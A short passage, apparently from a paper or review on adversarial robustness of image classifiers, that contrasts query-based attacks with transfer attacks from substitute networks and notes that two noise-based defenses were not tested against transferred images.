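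A successful query attack proves that an adversarial example exists. A failed one shows only that the method did not find one within the number of queries it used. Resistance to query attacks can still be useful to a service that hides its weights, charges for queries and watches for thousands of similar images. It protects less against an attacker who prepares images on a substitute network and sends each one once. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested their noise against such transferred images.
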